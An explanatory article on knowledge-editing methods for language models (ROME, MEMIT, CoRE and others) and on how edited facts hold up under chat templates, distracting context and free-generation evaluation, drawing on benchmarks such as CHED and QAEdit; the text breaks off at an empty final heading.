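# Do knowledge edits survive chat templates and instruction-style prompts?

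## What changes when an edited fact is asked for in a chat?

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A model stores a great deal of information about the world in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and some of that information was wrong to begin with or has gone out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a single fact is far too expensive, so researchers have built methods that alter a small part of the network, often within seconds. These methods aim to change the model's answer about that fact without affecting its other answers.

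*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an edit meant to make a model associate Tim Cook with Amazon instead of Apple. Researchers write such a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. Here s is Tim Cook, r is "is employed by" and o is Apple, and the edit replaces o with a new object o*, Amazon. The edit is deliberately false. Training text overwhelmingly pairs Cook with Apple, so if the edited model answers "Amazon", the edit is the only plausible cause.

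Most editing methods compute the change from an edit prompt, a short piece of plain text that stops just before the object of the fact, such as "Tim Cook is employed by". People almost never type such fragments. They ask a chat assistant a question, and the software around the model wraps it in extra text before passing it to the model. An edit that works on the fragment may fail on the wrapped question.

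### Five ways to ask for one fact

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on dialogues in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. Each message usually has one of three roles: system (text from the operator who runs the service), user, or assistant (the model's replies).

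Chat templates differ between model families. In Meta's Llama 3, the input opens with a begin-of-text token. Each message starts with a header, made of a start-of-header token, the role name, an end-of-header token and a blank line, and ends with an end-of-turn token. To get an answer, the software adds a header for the assistant, and the model writes from that point on. Alibaba's Qwen uses two markers. A start-of-message token comes before the role name and a line break, and an end-of-message token closes the message. The format that Park and colleagues used for Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model has no role names, only a pair of instruction markers around the user's text.

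Some templates also add text that the experimenter didn't write. If no system message is supplied, the Qwen2.5 template inserts a default one that describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. The Qwen3 template does not. Llama 3.1's template starts every conversation with a system turn containing a knowledge cutoff and a date. An experimenter who uses the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 template without writing a system prompt is therefore still testing with one.

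The question of Cook's employer can reach a model in at least five forms:

| Format | What the model receives | What stands before "Tim Cook" | Where the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sentence | "Tim Cook is employed by" | Nothing, or a begin-of-text token | Right after "by" |
| Raw question | "Which company employs Tim Cook?" | "Which company employs" | Right after the question mark |
| Question in a user turn | The same question inside the chat template | The user header and "Which company employs" | After the assistant header |
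| The same with a system prompt | An operator's instruction, such as a request for short answers, then the question | The system turn, the user header and "Which company employs" | After the assistant header |
| User turn with assistant prefill | A user message, then an assistant turn that already begins "Tim Cook is employed by" | The whole user turn and the assistant header | Right after "by" |

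A base model given the raw question may well answer it, but it may also continue with more questions, as if the text were a quiz. With assistant prefill, the experimenter writes the opening words of the assistant's reply and the model continues them. In Park and colleagues' prefill test of chat contexts, the user turn held a remark about a new iPhone case, and the assistant turn opened with the edit prompt. All the role markers were present, but the model still had a sentence to complete. A good result with a prefill therefore does not show what happens when a user simply asks for the fact.

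### How a locate-then-edit method writes the new fact

Most experiments on edits in chat concern locate-then-edit methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which was designed to insert a single fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once.

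Both methods rest on a claim about where a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, recalls facts. A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. For ROME, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its normal value. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They concluded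 that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall what the model associates with a subject as it processes the end of the name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the place where the model writes its answer.

The editing step treats one weight matrix, W, in such a feed-forward layer as a memory. Multiplying W by an input vector, the key, gives another vector, the value. To move Cook to Amazon, the method needs a key that represents Cook and a value that makes the model write "Amazon".

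The key is the vector that enters W at the token "Cook" when the model processes the edit prompt. GPT-style models work from left to right, so this vector depends on "Tim Cook" and any text before the name, but not on "is employed by". Because earlier text shifts the key, ROME averages it over 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, each placed before the name.

The method finds the value by gradient descent. It keeps all weights fixed, treats the output at the token "Cook" as a free vector, and adjusts that vector until the model gives "Amazon" a high probability as the continuation of the edit prompt, again with random snippets in front. Park and colleagues ran 25 gradient steps in their MEMIT experiments. ROME adds a penalty for changing how the model continues "Tim Cook is a", so that the edit changes Cook's employer but not who he is. MEMIT sets a target for the hidden state at the top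 of a range of layers, 3 to 8 in the base model GPT-J, and spreads the change across all of them. The lowest layer closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on up.

What is left is linear algebra. Stack the keys of all the edits as the columns of a matrix K and the wanted values as the columns of V, and call the original weights $W_0$. In the notation of Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, the new weights are

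$$W = W_0 + (V - W_0K)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

The term $V - W_0K$ is the error to correct, the wanted output minus the layer's current output. The remaining factors fit this correction into the matrix so that it applies to inputs that resemble $K$.

The matrix C protects the layer's other associations. Meng and colleagues derived the MEMIT update from a least-squares problem with two sums, one over the associations the layer already holds and one over the new ones. Write $K_0$ for the keys of all the old associations. Solving the problem, and subtracting the same condition for the old weights alone, gives the formula above with $C = K_0K_0^\top$. Training doesn't produce a list of the old keys, but the formula needs only $K_0K_0^\top$, which can be estimated from a sample of ordinary text. ROME used Wikipedia. In MEMIT, C is the average of $kk^\top$ over the sampled keys, multiplied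 by a constant λ with a typical value of 15,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes λ as controlling how strongly the layer retains old associations relative to new ones. In effect, C captures which directions in key space ordinary text uses heavily, and its inverse steers the change away from them.

For a single edit with key k and value v, the formula reduces to something easier to picture. Suppose that some other key k′ arrives at the edited layer. The output then changes by

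$$(W - W_0)\,k' = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{1 + k^\top C^{-1}k}\;(v - W_0k).$$

Every input gets the same correction, which turns Apple into Amazon, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. For an unrelated subject, the number should be close to zero. For the key used in the edit, it is less than 1, because MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. ROME's formula doesn't have the 1 in the denominator, so the edited key gets the full correction. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, with an exact constraint in ROME and a least-squares compromise in MEMIT. The MEMIT paper suggests that the exact constraint may be why ROME held up better under rewording when only a few edits were made.

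The edit's effect in a chat depends partly on this number. Here k′ is the vector at "Cook" when a template, and perhaps a system prompt, comes before the name. The derivation does not guarantee that this k′ is close to the k used in the edit.

### Other kinds of editor

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) survey the alternatives in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning continues ordinary gradient training on the new fact, often in only one layer to limit the damage. Hypernetwork editors, such as MEND, first train a second network, which then turns the gradient for each new fact into a weight update. External-memory editors leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC stores the edits and uses a classifier to decide whether a query concerns one of them; if it does, a separate small model answers. IKE retrieves worked examples of the edit and places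 them in the prompt. AlphaEdit belongs with ROME and MEMIT, but it projects the weight change into the null space of the knowledge to preserve. Roughly, this confines the update to directions that the keys for that knowledge do not use.

There is less evidence on how these other families perform in chat. Park and colleagues tested MEND and IKE with 1,000 edits and a strict criterion for success, but left them out of the main comparison because both methods succeeded on only 0 to 1% of the facts.

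### What the template can change

One difference between the edit prompt and a user's question about the same fact is the text before the subject. In the edit prompt, "Tim Cook" comes first or follows a few random words. In the MEMIT code that Park and colleagues describe, those words begin with common starters such as "The", "Therefore" or "Because". In a chat, the subject follows a role header, often a system message, and sometimes several earlier turns. Any of this can change the key at "Cook", and the snippets that the method averaged over contain no role markers. Computing the key inside the template is an obvious remedy, but whether it helps is a separate question.

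Turning a sentence into a question can also move the relation to the other side of the subject's name. In "Which company employs Tim Cook?" the relation comes before the name and feeds into the key, while in "Tim Cook is employed by" it comes after the name and cannot. This happens with or without a chat template, so an experiment that goes from a raw sentence to a templated question changes both the word order and the template. Without the raw question as a control, the experiment cannot show which change did the harm.

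In a chat, the model also starts its answer from a different position. The method optimizes the value vector only to make "Amazon" highly probable immediately after "by". In Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall, attention carries information about the subject from the position of "Cook" to the last position of the prompt. When the question is in a user turn, that last position is the end of the assistant header, separated from the name by the question mark, the end-of-turn token and the rest of the header. The attention heads that retrieve the edited value at "by" may retrieve it less well, or retrieve something else, at the end of the header. An assistant prefill puts the last position back at "by", which is one reason to expect prefill tests to overstate how well an edit works in a chat.

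The form of the reply also changes. A sentence fragment calls for a single word, but a chat assistant tends to reply in whole sentences. Asked about Cook's employer, it may begin "Tim Cook is the" and name the company later. By then the model has written the subject again itself. The edited layer also acts on that second "Cook", which has a different key because different text precedes it. A longer reply also gives the model room to mention Amazon and then drift back to Apple. Scores that check only the next token miss this, and so does teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while scoring it.

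Each of these changes could weaken an edit. Park and colleagues found lower success when distracting text came from the user, but experiments are needed to measure such losses and identify their causes.

### How benchmarks score an edit

Papers on knowledge editing commonly use three measures. Efficacy, which Zhang and colleagues call reliability, is success on the edit prompt itself. If the edit changes Tim Cook's employer to Amazon, the model should complete "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon". Generalization is success on rewordings of that prompt, such as "Tim Cook, who is employed by". Locality, which many papers call specificity, is whether the model keeps the answers that the edit should not change. Park and colleagues test it with another subject who has the same original answer. Kevan Parekh is also an Apple executive, so the model should still name Apple as his employer. An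 editing method can do well on one measure at the expense of another. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on individual facts for the ROME study, efficacy reached 100%, but the model then passed only about 10% of the tests on neighbouring subjects.

Studies use very different rules for what counts as a successful edit. In CounterFact, the benchmark that the ROME study introduced, an edit succeeds if the model gives o* a higher probability than o after the prompt, even if it would never write o*. ZsRE, an older question-answering dataset, requires o* to be the model's most probable answer. Park and colleagues let the model write up to 50 tokens and require that o* appear and o not appear. Under their rule, the reply "Tim Cook left Apple for Amazon" fails because it mentions Apple, although a person who asked would count the edit as a success. The format can affect results under such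 rules because a chat reply has more words that could be right or wrong than a sentence ending does.

CounterFact has 21,919 records. Each pairs one false statement to insert with two reworded prompts, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects and three for generating free text. The prompts are sentences to complete, whereas ZsRE consists of questions. Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on 10,000 ZsRE records, each with one fact to edit, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. They point out that the unrelated fact is a weak test of locality, because edits tend to damage facts about closely related subjects, and a fact drawn at random is rarely about one of those.

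In their standard form, CounterFact and ZsRE both score raw prompts. On CounterFact, ROME in GPT-2 XL reached 100% efficacy and 96.4% on reworded prompts, and it passed 75.4% of the neighbour tests, against 78.1% for the unedited model. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same three measures. These results established the reputation of locate-then-edit methods. Both models are base models without a chat template, so neither study could have meaningfully tested a user turn. Park and colleagues edited instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, but their main results still come from prompts without a template. ZsRE's questions look closer to a chat, since a user might type one, but in the standard test the model receives only the question, with no header before it and no assistant turn in which to answer.

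## Do edits made on plain text hold when the preceding text comes from a user?

Park and colleagues built a benchmark, CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), to measure how much preceding text weakens an edit. They put a distracting sentence before the edit prompt as plain text, and in a smaller experiment they put the same kind of sentence in a user's message.

### How CHED chooses its distracting sentences

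CHED starts from the edits in CounterFact. For each one, it lists every entity one link away from s, o or o* in Wikidata, a public database of linked entities. These neighboring entities are called hop words. Removing numbers, addresses and names already in the triple left 21,782 edits and 4.3 million hop words, of which only 117,894 were distinct. Generic entries made up much of the list, with "United States of America" appearing 22,407 times.

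The team made 1,000 edits with MEMIT in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model with 8 billion weights. Sentences about the old object's most common neighbours lowered the success rate by 2.9 points, and sentences about its rarest neighbours lowered it by 18.2. CHED therefore takes the ten rarest neighbours of each entity and keeps the five whose word embeddings (vectors that stand for meaning) are closest to the entity's. Of the six selection rules the team compared, this one did the most harm, but it was only 2.6 points worse than picking neighbours at random. CHED's sentences are therefore not much more harmful than an arbitrary remark about something connected with the old object.

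OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each hop word. It was told to lead naturally into the edit prompt and to avoid the subject, the old object and the new object. For example, one edit moves the band Anaal Nathrakh from Birmingham to Philadelphia. A sentence related to the old object mentions residents who enjoy the River Tame, and the edited model then has to complete "Anaal Nathrakh, that was created in". A second set of sentences names the subject or one of the objects. GPT-4o mini rated how naturally the edit prompt followed, and the average was 3.4 out of 5. The wording seems to matter little, however, because the hop word alone harmed the edit nearly as much as the full sentence.

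### What a distracting sentence does on raw text

Park and colleagues scored these tests with their 50-token rule, which requires the new answer o* and forbids the old answer o, to catch models that start with the new answer and then return to the old one. After an edit changed Melilla's continent from Africa to Europe, one model completed a sentence about the continent with "Europe" but went on to call Melilla the northernmost city in Africa. The rule also fails some edits that held. After an edit changed the actor Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch, the model wrote "Dutch" and added that he has a good understanding of French, which failed the rule because it mentioned the old answer.

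The table gives success rates after 1,000 edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no chat template. CoRE is the team's own editing method, proposed as a remedy.

| Text before the edit prompt | Unedited model | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Sentence related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Sentence related to the old object | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Sentence naming the old object | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
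| Sentence related to the new object | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |
| Sentence naming the new object | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

MEMIT edits to Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model showed the same pattern. They succeeded 86.5% of the time without context, 71.0% after a sentence related to the old object, and 50.5% after a sentence naming that object.

When a sentence names the new object, the unedited model writes that object and omits the true one in 40.1% of cases, so a single sentence naming a rival answer can displace many facts the model learned in training. Edits lose a similar share, 44.5 points, when the sentence names the old object. Hints do relatively more harm to edits. After a related sentence, MEMIT loses 18.2 points, while the unedited model shifts by only 11.7. The comparison is rough, because an edit counts as failed if the model mentions the rival at all, while a fact counts as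 displaced in the unedited model only if the model writes the rival and omits its own answer.

Part of the fall to 46.4% probably comes from the scoring rule, which requires the old object to be absent. If the preceding sentence is about basketball, a model can correctly complete an edited fact with "soccer" and still fail because it mentions basketball within 50 tokens. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) retested MEMIT on CHED without that requirement. MEMIT scored 73.6% after sentences naming the old object, no worse than the 70.4% it scored after sentences related to it. The two papers may also have differed in other settings, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference.

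The model also carries 1,000 edits at once. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that, for facts that nobody edited, a long run of edits changes how much a model relies on its own memory versus an outside document. Some of the sensitivity that CHED measures could therefore come from accumulated changes to the model rather than a weakness in the edit under test.

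### Why the old answer comes back

The effect of sentences that name the old object has a simple explanation. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that language models raise the probability of tokens already in the context, even random ones, which the paper calls contextual entrainment. A sentence that mentions Apple would thus make "Apple" a likelier answer whatever the sentence meant. This can't fully explain the effect of CHED's related sentences, which almost never contain the old object. There, an association, such as the one between the River Tame and Birmingham, must make the old answer likelier.

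Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for the cause inside the network. They tested several models, including the same Llama model, and placed one of three texts before the edit prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" when the edit had changed the answer to Donald Trump. After the summary, the Llama model gave the old answer in 53% of cases with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit. The team kept only cases in which at least one edited model had already gone back to the old answer, so these rates don't apply to edits in general.

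In a more informative tracing experiment, they replaced single hidden states in a run on the plain edit prompt with the corresponding states from a run with the distracting text. At the subject's last token, roughly in layers 5 to 15, the distracting text slowed the rise of the new answer but did little to raise the old one. The old answer came in later, when certain attention heads carried it to the position where the model generates its answer. These heads account for part of the reversal. Switching them off after MEMIT edits lowered the old answer's probability from 56.9% to 37.4%, but raised the new answer's only from 15.7% to 18.4%.

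A locate-then-edit method depends on both the subject's last token and the later attention. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that current editing methods may only suppress the old fact and leave it in the model. If so, the right context can still bring it back.

### Moving the sentence into a user's message

For the chat experiment, Park and colleagues again used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the raw condition, the edit prompt followed the context sentence as plain text. In the chat condition, the context sentence was the whole user message, and the edit prompt followed as an assistant prefill. The team judged only the first 10 tokens of each reply, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because a shorter reply leaves less room for the old object to appear.

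The experiment used three kinds of context: the CHED sentences, the same sentences with a random word in place of the hop word, and random sentences. The next table shows success rates for five editors. PMET, JEEP and EMMET are successors of MEMIT. "Related" means a CHED sentence related to the old object, and "random" means the random sentences used as its control.

| Editor | Related, raw text | Related, user turn | Random, raw text | Random, user turn |
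|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5% | 73.9% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| PMET | 66.0% | 54.2% | 71.8% | 66.2% |
| JEEP | 62.6% | 56.7% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| EMMET | 93.1% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| CoRE | 93.8% | 84.9% | 95.4% | 92.2% |

For MEMIT, moving a random sentence into the user turn lowered the score by 5.0 points. In eight of the nine MEMIT conditions the paper reports, the drop from using a user turn was between 3.0 and 5.4 points. In the ninth, which used sentences related to the old object, it was 12.6 points. Compared with a random sentence, these distracting sentences lowered the score by 5.9 points on raw text and by 13.5 points in a user turn. If the effects of format and distraction simply added up, MEMIT should have scored about 81% with distracting sentences in a user turn, but it scored 73.9%, so some 7 or 8 points come from the combination.

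Not every editor showed the general loss of about five points. With random sentences, PMET lost 5.6 points, but JEEP and EMMET lost nothing. This is weak evidence that EMMET is robust, because EMMET badly damaged the model in the 1,000-edit test, and an edit that overrides nearly everything will also override a distracting sentence. Its average on five tests of general ability was 7.4%, against 49.9% for the unedited model, and its locality score was 14.7%, against 48.1%. JEEP left general ability mostly intact, though it started from a much lower success rate. Unlike MEMIT, it rewrites some late layers (22 to 24) as well as an early one. It is not known whether this protects its edits from the user turn.

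For the random sentences, MEMIT's raw-text scores in the paper's three parallel columns are 94.6%, 92.4% and 93.4%, although nothing in the design suggests that they should differ. A two-point gap in these figures could therefore be noise, but a gap of 12.6 points is well outside that range.

The team also measured the average probability that the model gave to the new object, and by this measure distraction adds almost no extra loss. Moving the context into the user turn lowered the new object's probability under MEMIT by 6.7 points for sentences related to the old object and by 6.2 for random ones. The success rates may still differ because a related sentence has already made the old object a close second, so a similar loss lets it overtake the new object more often. The published averages fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show how the old object's probability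 changed.

### What the chat experiment leaves out

Models that complete a sentence with the edited fact can still fail to give that fact when instructed to. This experiment cannot detect that failure because it uses a prefill instead of having a user ask for the fact.

The raw condition also has no roles. Park and colleagues present the experiment as a comparison of user and assistant contexts, but they compare a user turn with text outside any template. Moving the sentence into a user turn changes three things at once: the sentence gets a user label, a message boundary separates it from the edit prompt, and the exchange becomes odd, because an assistant seldom answers a remark about a phone case by starting a sentence about Tim Cook's job.

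A message boundary alone can change how a model uses earlier text. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions, either in one message or in two. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. The study tested instructions, not facts. Putting the same preceding text in an earlier assistant message would separate the effect of the user label from that of the boundary.

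### Do models pay too much attention to users?

Park and colleagues suspect that training models to satisfy users makes them pay too much attention to what users write, and so easier to distract. As evidence, they report an Average Contribution Score, the share of cases in which the hop word gets more attention than any other word in the preceding sentence. They measure attention from the last position in the text and average it over all layers and heads. Random attention would give a score of about 0.21.

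In the unedited model, the score for sentences related to the old object rose from 0.618 on raw text to 0.689 in a user turn. In the model edited with MEMIT, it rose from 0.591 to 0.697. Hop words thus stand out more when the sentence comes from a user, even without an edit. This part of the result agrees with the conjecture.

The scores don't fit the explanation that extra attention to the user's words caused the failures. The score rose most for random words, from 0.406 to 0.537 in the unedited model and from 0.447 to 0.608 under MEMIT, but random words did far less damage in the user turn than words related to the old object. Higher scores also don't go with larger losses across editors. JEEP had the highest score in the user turn, 0.776, but lost 5.9 points with related sentences, less than half of MEMIT's loss.

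The measure also can't show whether a model pays too much attention to users. It ranks words within the preceding sentence and doesn't account for how much attention that sentence receives compared with "Tim Cook" or the rest of the prompt. A user's message could get less attention overall and still raise the score if its hop word ranked first more often. Chat results for a base model would help, because base models aren't trained to please users, but the team could test GPT-J only on raw text.

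Evidence from outside knowledge editing is mixed. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared how strongly models are influenced by claims from users and from documents. Documents had more influence on average, with a user-to-document influence ratio of 0.895. Llama 3.1 70B, a relative of the model that Park and colleagues edited, favored users most, with a ratio of 1.55. But users in that study asserted an answer, whereas a CHED user makes a passing remark. The conjecture remains plausible for the Llama family, though the attention scores do little to support it.

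### CoRE, the proposed remedy

CoRE (Context Robust Editing) changes how MEMIT computes the key and the value but keeps its closed-form weight update. It replaces MEMIT's random snippets with 15 sentences per edit, five generated from each of the subject (s), the original object (o) and the new object (o*). The target vector then has to make the model produce "Amazon" even when the text before the edit prompt is about Apple.

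On its own, this could produce a vector that suits those 15 sentences and no others. Park and colleagues had found that after 1,000 MEMIT edits, the hidden states at the subject's last token differed more from one preceding sentence to another than they had before editing. CoRE therefore adds a penalty to the loss that the gradient descent minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\rVert^2 .$$

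Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer ℓ when sentence i comes first, L is the number of layers in the sum and D is the length of each hidden state. This λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ in MEMIT's matrix C. The weights stay fixed during this step, so only changes to the target vector can reduce the penalty. Among the vectors that yield "Amazon", the penalty favours one that the later layers process similarly whatever the preceding text. In Llama 3, the team edited layer 3 and applied the penalty to the next 28 layers, with λ at 0.04. Stronger penalties tended to preserve general ability better but lower the success rate without context.

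An edit can also fail because earlier text is missing. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studied models that learn new facts by training on a whole passage. The models recalled those facts poorly without the passage, and putting it before the question almost recovered the lost probability. In both cases, recall depends on the text that preceded the new fact during editing, and CoRE's penalty is meant to reduce this dependence.

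On raw text, MEMIT's success rate after sentences related to the old object was 72.7%. The new sentences alone raised it to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. After sentences naming the old object, the rate rose from 46.4% to 49.8% and then to 55.4%. General ability and locality stayed at about MEMIT's level, but locality was only 34.8%, down from 48.1% before editing. CoRE gained little on ZsRE's plain questions, scoring 50.0% to MEMIT's 48.7%. The CHED test also somewhat favours CoRE, because CoRE trains on sentences generated from the same three words that CHED uses to build its own.

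General improvements in editing may bring similar robustness. In the *SUIT* rerun of CHED, which tests edits after sentences related to the old object, MEMIT scored 70.4%, AlphaEdit scored 87.9%, and the paper's own method, which confines the key and value to directions specific to the edit, scored 91.2%. Neither of the two stronger methods trains against distracting sentences. The rerun didn't include CoRE or put the sentences in a user turn, so how these methods compare with CoRE in a chat is unknown.

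In the user-turn test with sentences related to the old object, CoRE scored 84.9% and MEMIT 73.9%. Those scores were 8.9 and 12.6 points lower, respectively, than on raw text. With random sentences, the user turn lowered CoRE's score by 3.2 points and MEMIT's by 5.0. CoRE did not reduce the drop in average probability, however. With sentences related to the old object, the new object's probability fell from 89.7% to 81.7% under CoRE, slightly more than under MEMIT. CoRE's edits start with a higher probability for the new object, so fewer of them fail when the user turn lowers it. None of the 15 sentences that CoRE uses has a user header, so the method does not prepare edits for the template itself.

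## How much of the loss comes from the prompt, and how much from free generation?

Park and colleagues used free generation in all their tests, so their results can't show how much it weakens an edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varies the prompt and the generation method separately. In its results, free generation does far more damage than the change of prompt, much of it after the model has given the right answer.

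### Questions the model got wrong

The QAEdit benchmark has 19,249 questions from three sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions collected by OpenAI). GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a reworded version. In one record, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target is "Horacio Coppola". The edit prompt is already a question, so QAEdit leaves out the step from sentence to question.

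Unlike CounterFact edits, which insert falsehoods, QAEdit edits correct mistakes. The team scored each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, had criticised common editing datasets for skipping this check, without which an editor can get credit for a fact the model already knew.

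Yang and colleagues applied each edit separately to the original model. They used ROME (in a variant that computes its keys more consistently), MEMIT, MEND, FT-M, WISE and GRACE. FT-M fine-tunes the model with a loss on the answer's tokens only. WISE keeps edited knowledge in a separate "side memory" and routes each query either there or to the original weights. GRACE stores its edits in a lookup table attached to one layer.

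### The four parts of a test

Teacher forcing makes a test easier in two ways. First, the tester reads off all the answer tokens in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes, so a mistake in one token can't affect the next. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking who wrote "If I Were a Boy", where the target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model gets the first word wrong, predicting "Beyoncé", but is then given the correct "BC". It goes on to predict "Jean", "Toby" and "Gad" correctly and scores three out of five. When it generates freely, it answers "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero. Second, teacher forcing reveals the answer's length, because the tester reads exactly as many tokens as the right answer has.

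Yang and colleagues divide a test into four parts:

- the input, which is the bare question or the question with a task instruction;
- the generation strategy, which is teacher forcing or free generation;
- the truncation, which cuts the output at the right answer's length or lets the model run until it produces a stop token such as a full stop or a line break;
- the metric, which is the share of answer tokens that match or the verdict of a judge, here GPT-4o mini, on the whole reply.

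Editing methods are usually tested on the bare question with teacher forcing, and the output is cut to the right answer's length and scored by token matching. The paper that introduced WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding) calls this synthetic evaluation, and the WILD framework replaces all four choices. The older practice spread partly through shared code. The WILD paper reports teacher forcing in the evaluation scripts of ROME and IKE and in EasyEdit, a popular editing toolkit that now supports both kinds of evaluation. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the original test settings of twelve editing methods and found free generation in only one.

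On QAEdit, average success on the edit prompt across three models and six editors fell from 95.6% under synthetic evaluation to 38.9% under WILD. (The 96.8% and 38.5% in the paper's abstract are for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.) Success also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's questions aren't the main reason for the drop. GRACE and WISE together average under 7% on QAEdit under WILD, and without them the drop on QAEdit is smaller, from about 94% to 56%.

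### What each change costs

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 random QAEdit samples. They used a short instruction: "Please answer the question:", then "Q:" and the question, then "A:" on a new line. The table starts with their results under synthetic evaluation, and each later column replaces one more part of that evaluation.

| Editor | Synthetic evaluation | Add the instruction | Then free generation | Then the judge | Then natural stopping |
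|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The four editors other than GRACE lose an average of 53 points between the first column and the last. Replacing truncation with natural stopping accounts for 25 of those points, replacing teacher forcing with free generation for 15, changing the metric to a judge for 8, and adding the instruction for 6. By this count, the prompt explains about an eighth of the loss.

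According to the abstract of the published version, teacher forcing is the most severe problem because it leaks both the content and the length of the answer. The controlled tests show that leaking the length matters more. With the bare question, removing the right answer's tokens but keeping its length lowered ROME's score by only 1.8 points. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered the score by another 47.6 points.

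ROME's score of 55.6% on Llama-3-8b in the last column calls for caution, because ROME scored 69.1% in the full WILD run with the same four settings. With a sample of 3,000, the difference is too large to be chance, and the two runs' synthetic scores differ by less than a point. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the runs used different stop tokens. If so, the choice of stop token affects ROME's score more than the instruction does.

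### The same instruction can hurt or help

The instruction's share looks small partly because the table adds it first, while teacher forcing is still covering up mistakes. The same experiments also give its effect under the other ways of scoring. These are the changes, in percentage points, when the instruction replaces the bare question:

| How the answer is produced and scored | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
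|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, token matching | −6.3 | −5.5 | −5.8 | −7.0 | −58.6 |
| Free generation cut at the answer's length, token matching | −20.0 | −11.6 | −14.3 | −17.3 | −96.0 |
| Free generation cut at the answer's length, judge | −24.9 | −17.1 | −18.2 | −21.8 | −98.9 |
| Free generation with natural stopping, judge | +32.6 | +7.8 | +6.8 | +6.2 | −30.1 |

The instruction causes two to three times as much loss in free generation as under teacher forcing. This is probably because the instruction weakens the edit just enough that the first token is sometimes wrong. Teacher forcing replaces the wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next, but in free generation the model continues from its mistake.

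The effect reverses in the last row, where generation stops naturally and every editor except GRACE does better with the instruction than without it. A bare question gives no hint of how long the answer should be. FT-M shows the result most clearly, since its edits produce the right opening every time but a correct reply only 20.2% of the time. The model seems to stop sooner when the prompt uses the "Q:" and "A:" layout, which is common in lists of questions with short answers. Yang and colleagues also credit the instruction with better termination. The instruction makes the new answer less likely to appear, but also less likely to be spoiled when it does. An experiment that reports only the final score can't separate these two effects.

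### Why GRACE fails when the wording changes

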